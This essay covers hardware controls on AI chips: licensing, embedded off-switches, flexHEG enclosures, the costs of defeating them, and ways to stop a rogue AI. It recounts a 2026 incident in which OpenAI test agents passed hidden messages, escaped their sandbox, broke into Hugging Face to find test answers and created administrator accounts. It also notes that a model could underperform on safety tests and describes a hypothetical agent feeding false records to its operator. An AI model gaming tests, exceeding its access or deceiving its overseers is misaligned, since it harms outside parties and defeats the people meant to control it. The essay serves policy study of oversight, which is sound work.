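A chip that fails a location check still works for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore want AI chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission, so that the authority could stop them without physical access. Nvidia tried a much weaker restriction in 2021, when it made some graphics cards slow down when used to mine cryptocurrency.

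### The mining limiter

Miners of Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. They earned money by having the cards make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with a driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced the limit and a separate line of Nvidia products for miners.

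An owner could not get around the limiter by writing a driver without it, because the card checked for Nvidia's signature. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company as saying, "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver."

Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations by releasing a test driver for developers, version 470.05, that contained internal code for turning it off. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and that it had no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies and could keep using them. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some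 of the limiter's other checks still worked.

Nvidia brought the limit back with a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. From late May it also applied the limit to newly made cards of three more powerful models, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", as it had announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The makers of mining software then recovered the lost speed in stages.

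| Date | What changed | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | 100% in some configurations |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner finds a partial workaround | 68–70% |
| 8 May 2022 | NiceHash unlocks most cards | 100% |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash unlocks cards with the newest limiter | 90% |
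| 13 October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter in driver 522.25 | 100% |

TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) gives the August date. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* reports that NBMiner's workaround ran on Nvidia's latest drivers. Another program used the remaining 30% of a card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reported that in early 2022 hackers who had broken into Nvidia's network claimed to be selling a complete bypass.

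NiceHash released the full unlock in May 2022, judging by the date of TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which the unlock raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million guesses a second to about 109 million. The two newest models stayed limited a little longer, until the release described in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

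On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not need graphics cards. A month later, Nvidia removed the limiter without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then the limiter had no purpose, as PC Gamer noted in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

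The limiter partly worked. It slowed mining somewhat on most cards for about a year, when mining was more profitable than it was by the time the full unlock arrived. But it was much easier to defeat than the Xbox One. Nobody had to open a card, and once one programmer had found a workaround, every miner could download it. The limiter also had to distinguish mining from all the other work a card might do, so programmers could try to disguise the mining or work around the detection.

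### A licence to operate

A licensed chip does nothing until it has permission, so a licensing system does not have to recognise forbidden work. The mining limiter did have to, because it allowed everything except one activity.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, set out such a system in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every powerful AI chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that controls whether the rest of the chip may run. It would work in four steps:

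1. The module checks that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date.
2. It checks for a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator has issued for that particular chip.
3. If either check fails, it blocks the chip.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner applies for a new one, and the issuer grants or refuses it.

A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of an owner who refused a legally required check. It could also attach conditions. According to *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, suggested that developers might have to show that a model had passed a safety test before deploying it.

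Some companies already sell hardware on similar terms. Intel's On Demand product unlocks features of its server processors for customers who pay. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares On Demand to a RAND scheme in which an AI chip with an expired licence would fall back to 1% of its normal speed.

CNAS wanted to introduce licensing in stages. A firmware update could put an early version on chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely. The next chips would show permanent signs of tampering, and later generations would resist tampering on their own. CNAS thought leading chip companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chips already smuggled into China would have no such module.

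CNAS acknowledged that companies do not usually design these commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip. Nvidia's H100 can already verify signed firmware, but Ansari quotes RAND's warning that its protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The proposal also relies on one module making one decision. The Xbox One's boot ROM had the same weakness, and two well-timed drops in voltage bypassed it.

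### Thousands of switches in one chip

James Petrie, a researcher who had earlier helped to propose an off-switch in firmware, wants to spread the decision across the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of "security blocks". Each is a small circuit in charge of some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. The blocks work independently:

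1. A block generates a random number, and the chip sends it to whoever authorises its use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
3. The block verifies the signature using a public key built into its wiring, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

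The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. As with attestation, the fresh random number stops an owner from reusing an old reply. Suppose that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each receive two licences a day for five years:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 trillion licences

Even then, the chance that a new 128-bit number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶.

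Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. A chip with security blocks stops working when its allowance runs out, so the authoriser does not have to send an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by shielding the chip or leaving it disconnected. Disconnecting a chip defeats a location check, but a disconnected chip with security blocks would soon use up its allowance.

The blocks contain no secret, so someone who mapped every transistor would find only the public key, which does not help forge a licence. This is an advantage over the Intel and AMD servers that researchers broke in 2025 by extracting private keys.

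Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against glitching and against attackers who measure the chip's power use, since this protection takes up a good deal of space in bank cards. The objection seems right, but even if each block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only about 5% of the chip.

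Numbers also make the blocks harder to defeat. Suppose an attacker could fool any one block 99 times out of 100, but had to fool all 1,000 at once:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

This multiplication is valid only if the blocks fail independently. If they share a design mistake, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. That design stores 10,000 secret bits, the authoriser keeps a copy, and each licence must supply 50 bits that the block chooses at random. Someone who had recorded monthly licences for five years would know at most half the bits and have to guess about 25 of the 50. That takes some 34 million guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

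The blocks control only whether the chip can run. They cannot distinguish weather forecasting from training a dangerous model, and Petrie leaves open who should decide whether a chip may run.

### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that could enforce more detailed rules. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, commissioned the work. The device, called a flexHEG, is a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside:

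1. Data and instructions on their way in or out of the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor compares the work with a set of rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to train one model.
3. If the work is allowed, it encrypts the results and can sign a statement about what the chip did. If not, it blocks the chip.
4. At a set interval, perhaps every three months, it must install a firmware update or stop the chip from working.

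When the enclosure detects tampering, it erases secrets, including the key that signs the device's statements. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing large numbers of tiny fuses.

A flexHEG could address problems that location checks and simple off-switches cannot. It could require a special licence for very large training runs, even if the customer was in Beijing and the chip was legally in Malaysia. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other flexHEGs could decrypt them. Anthropic could then run Claude in a competitor's data centre with much less risk that the competitor would copy the model. Governments could prove to each other that they had kept below a training limit without revealing exactly how much computing power they had used.

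Some of the proposed rules would be hard to write. For instance, a flexHEG might halt training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

The enclosure has a single boundary, so engineers can concentrate their protection there, but an attacker who gets through it without setting off a sensor may gain access to everything inside. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Maintenance could also be awkward, since a technician would have to open the enclosure to replace a faulty memory chip.

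Regular updates would partly solve the problem Nvidia had with driver 470.05, because a faulty version would normally stop working within three months. But if the faulty version left out the code that requires updates, an owner could keep using it forever.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. In April 2026 Ansari put both flexHEGs and embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", which covers plausible designs that lack working prototypes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also treat protection against physical tampering as an unsolved problem.

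### Who might try to unlock the chips

How much protection a chip needs depends on who has it. Ansari separates possible attackers into three tiers:

| Tier | Attacker | Likely methods | What the protection must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Weak firmware, mistakes in the licence check, disguised work | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
| 2 | A well-funded private group in a permissive country | Power measurements and glitching on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
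| 3 | A state with a chip-analysis laboratory | Opening chips and editing circuits, or interfering with manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Companies in the first tier are the easiest to stop, because signed firmware and secure start-up already block many of their methods. Ansari does not expect any chip to resist a state's best laboratory indefinitely. But a laboratory that edits circuits has to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips.

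A state could do much more damage by inserting a backdoor during design or manufacturing, since every chip in a production run would then have it. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

Ansari's standard for states is modelled on nuclear inspections, in which a country may be able to cheat but runs a high risk of discovery. It suits a country that has signed an agreement and lets inspectors in, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips in Shanghai, which inspectors won't see.

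### The price of unlocking 100,000 chips

Ansari's argument about scale depends on how much work each chip takes, and some physical attacks are faster than editing circuits. One of the 2025 attacks on servers took three minutes.

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 AI chips, worth $30,000 each or $3 billion altogether, and the authoriser refuses to license them. Suppose also that any method of unlocking them takes $20 million of research, and that the attacker has 100 workstations running day and night. These figures are hypothetical.

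| Method | Work per chip | Cost per chip | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult physical attack | 100 hours | $50,000 | $5.02 billion | 11 years |
| Easy physical attack | 3 hours | $1,000 | $120 million | 4 months |
| Flaw shared by all the chips | Installing a file | $10 | $21 million | Days |

The difficult attack costs more than the chips and takes longer than they would stay useful. The easy one adds 4% to the price of the chips, which a smuggler would gladly pay. If the chips share a flaw, research makes up nearly all the cost, and attacking another 100,000 chips would add only $1 million.

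Petrie's main threat model is a secret project with $1 billion to spend, and the goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Under the assumptions above, even the difficult attack would not meet that goal. After paying for the research, the project could unlock 19,600 chips:

($1 billion − $20 million) ÷ $50,000 = 19,600

To keep the total below 10,000, the attack would have to cost more than $98,000 per chip.

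An attacker might also steal the authoriser's private key and use it to issue valid licences for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key and requiring several independent organisations to sign each licence, so that a thief would have to break into several of them.

### Who gets to turn the chips off

If the authoriser's keys were destroyed, no chip could ever get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of them in several countries, although each backup gives a thief another copy to try to steal.

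These risks lead to the common objection that an enemy could use an off-switch to shut down a country's AI. The designs partly address this. A hacker cannot send Petrie's chips a false command to turn off, because no such command exists. Licences would last for days, so a brief network failure would do no harm, and couriers could deliver new licences on storage devices during a long one. The flexHEG's tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

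But the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. If a data centre lost its electricity and network connection at the same time, as could easily happen in a war, it could not restart its chips until new licences arrived.

Buyers may worry more about the authoriser than about hackers. If Washington controlled the licences, it could use them in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Customers in the Gulf already fear being cut off, and an operating licence would give Washington a direct way to cut them off. Ansari considers remote disablement a matter of research technically but speculative politically, because many states would not accept it.

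Such fears could drive customers away from American chips. CNAS (2024) argued in a later paper that well-designed mechanisms could have the opposite effect, because the United States could restrict particular users instead of whole countries. The larger effect probably depends on the buyer. A country that otherwise could not buy the chips might accept a licence. The United Arab Emirates, whose government can now buy them without an export licence, would only lose by accepting such a condition.

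Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing control among several governments. If every government had to approve a licence, any one of them could shut the chips down, and if a majority were enough, a coalition could shut out its rivals. They also want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that buyers can check it for hidden functions.

Nvidia rejects kill switches altogether. CAIS Action Fund replies that it does not want them either. This is a reasonable defence of chip tracking, but it doesn't answer Nvidia's objection to kill switches.

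Nvidia can consistently oppose operating licences even though it deliberately limited cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060. It announced that limit before the card went on sale and did not apply it to cards that people had already bought, whereas an operating licence could disable a chip years after its owner had paid for it.

### Trusting guards instead of the chip

All these designs are meant to enforce rules on a chip inside a building that outsiders can't trust. An older approach is to control the building. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward method, but warns that chips are often placed where there is little oversight, for business and strategic reasons.

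Governments could agree to keep powerful AI chips only at a limited number of declared sites. Ansari recounts Haydn Belfield's proposal for a treaty on advanced chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chipmakers would report each chip they produced, and inspectors would compare those records with what they found. Cameras, seals and electricity meters would monitor the sites between visits. If a government broke the agreement, guards already at the site could cut the power without relying on anything inside the chips.

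Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If someone had replaced 1% of the chips at a site with dummies, a random check of 300 would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The cost also looks manageable. If a site with 100,000 chips needed 50 guards and inspectors at $200,000 a year each, they would cost $10 million a year. That is $100 per chip each year, or about 0.33% of the $30,000 price assumed above.

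Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, much higher than embedded off-switches or flexHEGs. The rating applies to ordinary periodic visits. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips for testing, are not yet feasible.

New chips should be fairly easy to track while so few factories can make them. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that could produce chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Undeclared sites are harder to find. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, but an observer cannot tell from electricity use alone whether the centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

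Developers may also learn to train models without large sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected through the ordinary internet. The machines that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can produce models that match the most advanced ones, which are far larger.

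Guards and inspectors also depend on the host state's cooperation. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, restarted its reactor and tested a bomb less than four years later. The expulsion clearly warned other countries but did not stop the reactor. A government that expelled AI inspectors could likewise keep using the chips, unless the chips needed new licences every few days. In that case, it would have to start trying to unlock them after other countries had already been alerted.

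The main weakness of an off-switch is that a holder with enough time and privacy may defeat it. Regular inspections would make up for this, because someone who needed months to unlock a large number of chips would have trouble hiding the work. CNAS thought that chips designed to reveal tampering without preventing it could be secure enough where occasional inspections were possible. Such chips should be easier to build than chips that must resist a government's laboratories on their own.

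## Stopping an AI that acts against its operators

In the earlier cases, people competed with each other for control of a machine. An AI that acts against its operators has to run on hardware that someone else houses and powers, so by Culp's law it should always lose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump making this argument in simpler terms, saying that people "always have something to stop them".

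Cutting the power stops any program, however capable. But to do this, whoever controls the hardware has to know that the AI needs stopping, be willing to accept the losses from shutting it down, and be able to reach every place where it runs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to fail on all of these points. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies resist turning off models that earn them money. They say AI companies that caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. They argue that a smarter AI would hide its plans until it had escaped, perhaps to stolen computers or to a country that refused to switch it off.

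The argument about hiding concerns an AI more intelligent than any person. But in July 2026, agents that were only trying to pass a test went unstopped for weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

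| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
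| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and shut them out |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's machines | OpenAI stopped the tests, then made the connection to Hugging Face |

OpenAI could have ended the tests with a command at any time. For most of those ten weeks, the people who could give that command did not know it was needed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the agents' messages to one another and what they meant, although another team had seen some of the messages in May.

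Ignorance is a weaker explanation for how staff responded to the alert of 27 June. They traced it to agents in the hacking test that were communicating in a way nobody had intended, but still advised that there was no need to stop. Two weeks later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts first flagged the break-in. Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. This protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents, which kept running at OpenAI for almost another week. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected its data.

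The two companies identified the source on 20 July, when they found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the next day.

OpenAI controlled the machines involved and its commands still worked, but even after it understood the problem, it needed several steps to stop everything. It ended the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July, but took until 23 July to shut down the work using that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. It also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, since another agent could have used them.

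### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read the reasoning that other models write as they work, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered.

Under the rule, staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a test. If it had applied to the 27 June alert, they would probably have paused the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so about an hour could pass between detection and a pause. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, which would have left time to pause the test.

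However, the rule does nothing if the monitor misses the behaviour. According to Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, data scientist Rumman Chowdhury thinks the demand for "a big off switch" also lets companies avoid the more basic problem that they give agents tools and credentials the agents do not need. The incident supports her view, because OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same login to an internal service, and they used it to exchange messages.

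### When the operator will not or cannot act

OpenAI wanted to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. After the incident, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act for cases where a company does not intervene. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident*. It would also require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

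An order still has to reach the right machines. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. They describe six steps, from the most precise to the most costly:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the behaviour | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI conceals it, or nobody is watching closely |
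| Disconnect the AI and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud company | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other parties' machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Network and building operators | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut off grid electricity | Utility, government | The site has backup power, or the AI uses machines abroad |

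Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medium-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false records, so the firm thinks nothing is wrong. The developer has no access to the machines, so it cannot shut the model down.

The data-centre operator could stop the AI in minutes but might refuse without a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Even if a utility cut the grid connection, the AI might keep running, since backup power recently kept data centres running in two cases when they lost theirs. The operator has physical control of the site, so it can turn off the backup supply too, while a utility controls only the line to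 the site.

These failures would be correlated, as the drone strikes on Amazon's separate zones in the Gulf were. A capable AI could deceive the firm, persuade an employee to delay and interfere with the shutdown software at the same time.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

If copies of an AI are running all over the world, no single operator can stop them. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three extreme measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. Michael Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

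The most violent is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, and the pulse would create sudden voltages in circuits on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, it would produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy many small components:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

Buildings would block much of this. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth, which leaves 50 volts, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded. Each warhead would also produce a field near peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the United States would need

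15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 warheads

The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive and fight back, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the pulses would look like a first strike. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable, and he prefers cutting the power to a data centre or a region when officials know which machines to target.

His second option, shutting down the internet, would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies, but would not destroy any of them. He considers three ways to do it:

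- **Routing.** The largest network companies would stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but Washington would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **The address system.** The internet's 13 root servers help computers turn names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day without them, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could carry on.
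- **Cables and exchanges.** Crews would disconnect the places where networks meet and where undersea cables come ashore. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

Vermeer thinks the address system might be the most practical target. Attacking any of the three targets would also disrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and armed forces, and people would have to track down the remaining copies of the AI without the internet. He judges a shutdown unlikely to be fully effective.

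The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would be simple programs that spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and destroy them. This could do far less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of the hunter too. Hugging Face's use of AI agents gives some support for a more modest version. The agents went through more than 17,000 records of the attack in hours instead of days, though people still had to rebuild the machines.

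Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should therefore plan together in advance and focus on prevention. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism does not apply to an AI still running in only a few known places.

### Deciding who is behind the attack

Officials would also have to work out that they were dealing with a rogue AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times at RAND, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. For example, they might want China's help against a rogue AI, but not if they thought China had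 launched the attack.

Many participants thought the United States lacked the means to respond. They asked for faster ways to analyse an attack, infrastructure that could better withstand one, and a detailed plan written in advance.

This uncertainty did little harm at Hugging Face. The company could shut out the attacker without identifying it, and found the source within days because OpenAI was also investigating and was willing to cooperate. A government considering a nuclear pulse or retaliation against another country could not act safely with so little information.

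### What one copy needs to run

Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or is about to. But a large model can't run well on just any computer, because the machine has to read billions of the model's weights for every token it produces. Those weights need to be in fast memory, and AI chips have far more of it than ordinary computers do.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, with an assumed 20% extra for the text it is working on, one copy needs:

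1,000 GB + 200 GB = 1,200 GB

An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory:

1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 chips

With eight chips per server, one copy would occupy two servers. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips alone would cost $480,000. The newer B300 has 288 GB of memory, so five would be enough.

A home computer could run the model by reading the weights from its drive as needed, but very slowly. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. If the drive reads 5 GB a second, each token takes more than six seconds, and 1,000 tokens take nearly two hours. The agents that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, so a copy this slow would be much less dangerous.

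This limits where a large model can hide, but many places remain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China. If these were all H100s, they would be enough for about 41,000 copies of the model. No American court could order the chips switched off. An AI would still need access to them, though, and their owners might notice that they had slowed down.

The AI would also have to get its weights out. RAND recommends limiting outgoing data to hinder thieves, and the same limits would slow down a model trying to copy itself. They don't help with open-weight models, which people have already copied. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after commercial AI services had blocked its requests. It ran the model on its own machines, where no supplier could refuse its requests or switch the model off. Other people can run a dangerous model the same way.

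Smaller models weaken the hardware limit further. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat, would halve the number of H100s needed to run Kimi K2, to about eight. A 30-billion-parameter model stored this way takes up 15 GB and fits in the 24 GB of an RTX 4090. Such a model is much less capable than the best ones, but developers keep getting more ability out of a given size. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then in four years a single chip could hold a model as capable as one that takes 16 chips today.

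Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it. For now, the most capable models probably need data-centre hardware to work at a useful speed, so an AI running in a few rented buildings is a more likely problem than one running on every laptop.

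### When other people need the machines

Even if officials find the right building, they may hesitate to turn it off, because other people depend on it. Stopping a suspicious system is worthwhile when

probability that it is dangerous × harm prevented > cost of stopping it

A 30-minute rule that suits a laboratory could be harmful in a hospital, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that pausing an internal test costs a company $50,000 and a break-in would do $10 million of damage. The company should pause the test if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%, even though most alarms at that level would be false. Now suppose that a system helps to run several hundred hospitals, that turning it off would do $100 million of harm through delayed treatment, and that leaving it on would do $1 billion of harm if it is dangerous. Officials should turn it off only if they think the chance that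 it is dangerous is at least 10%.

OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also said its new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's response counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that companies do not take models offline when they see warning signs. But the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer lost a service.

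A company that withdraws an AI product can face pressure from its customers to restore it. When OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Some users were emotionally attached to it. A hospital or a bank would have more serious reasons to object, and would have lawyers to help it do so.

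Armed forces that shut down their AI also risk facing an enemy that keeps its own running. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude, despite its distrust of Anthropic. A false alarm during a war could be disastrous, and an enemy might try to cause one by faking the signs of a rogue AI.

More selective switches would make shutdowns less disruptive. According to Axios, the software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim is doubtful for agents like those at OpenAI that found credentials on the internet that nobody had issued to them.

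Organisations can prepare to work without an AI system for a while. Hospitals already have paper procedures for computer failures. If they also practised working for a day without AI, a shutdown would do less harm, and officials could order one on weaker evidence.
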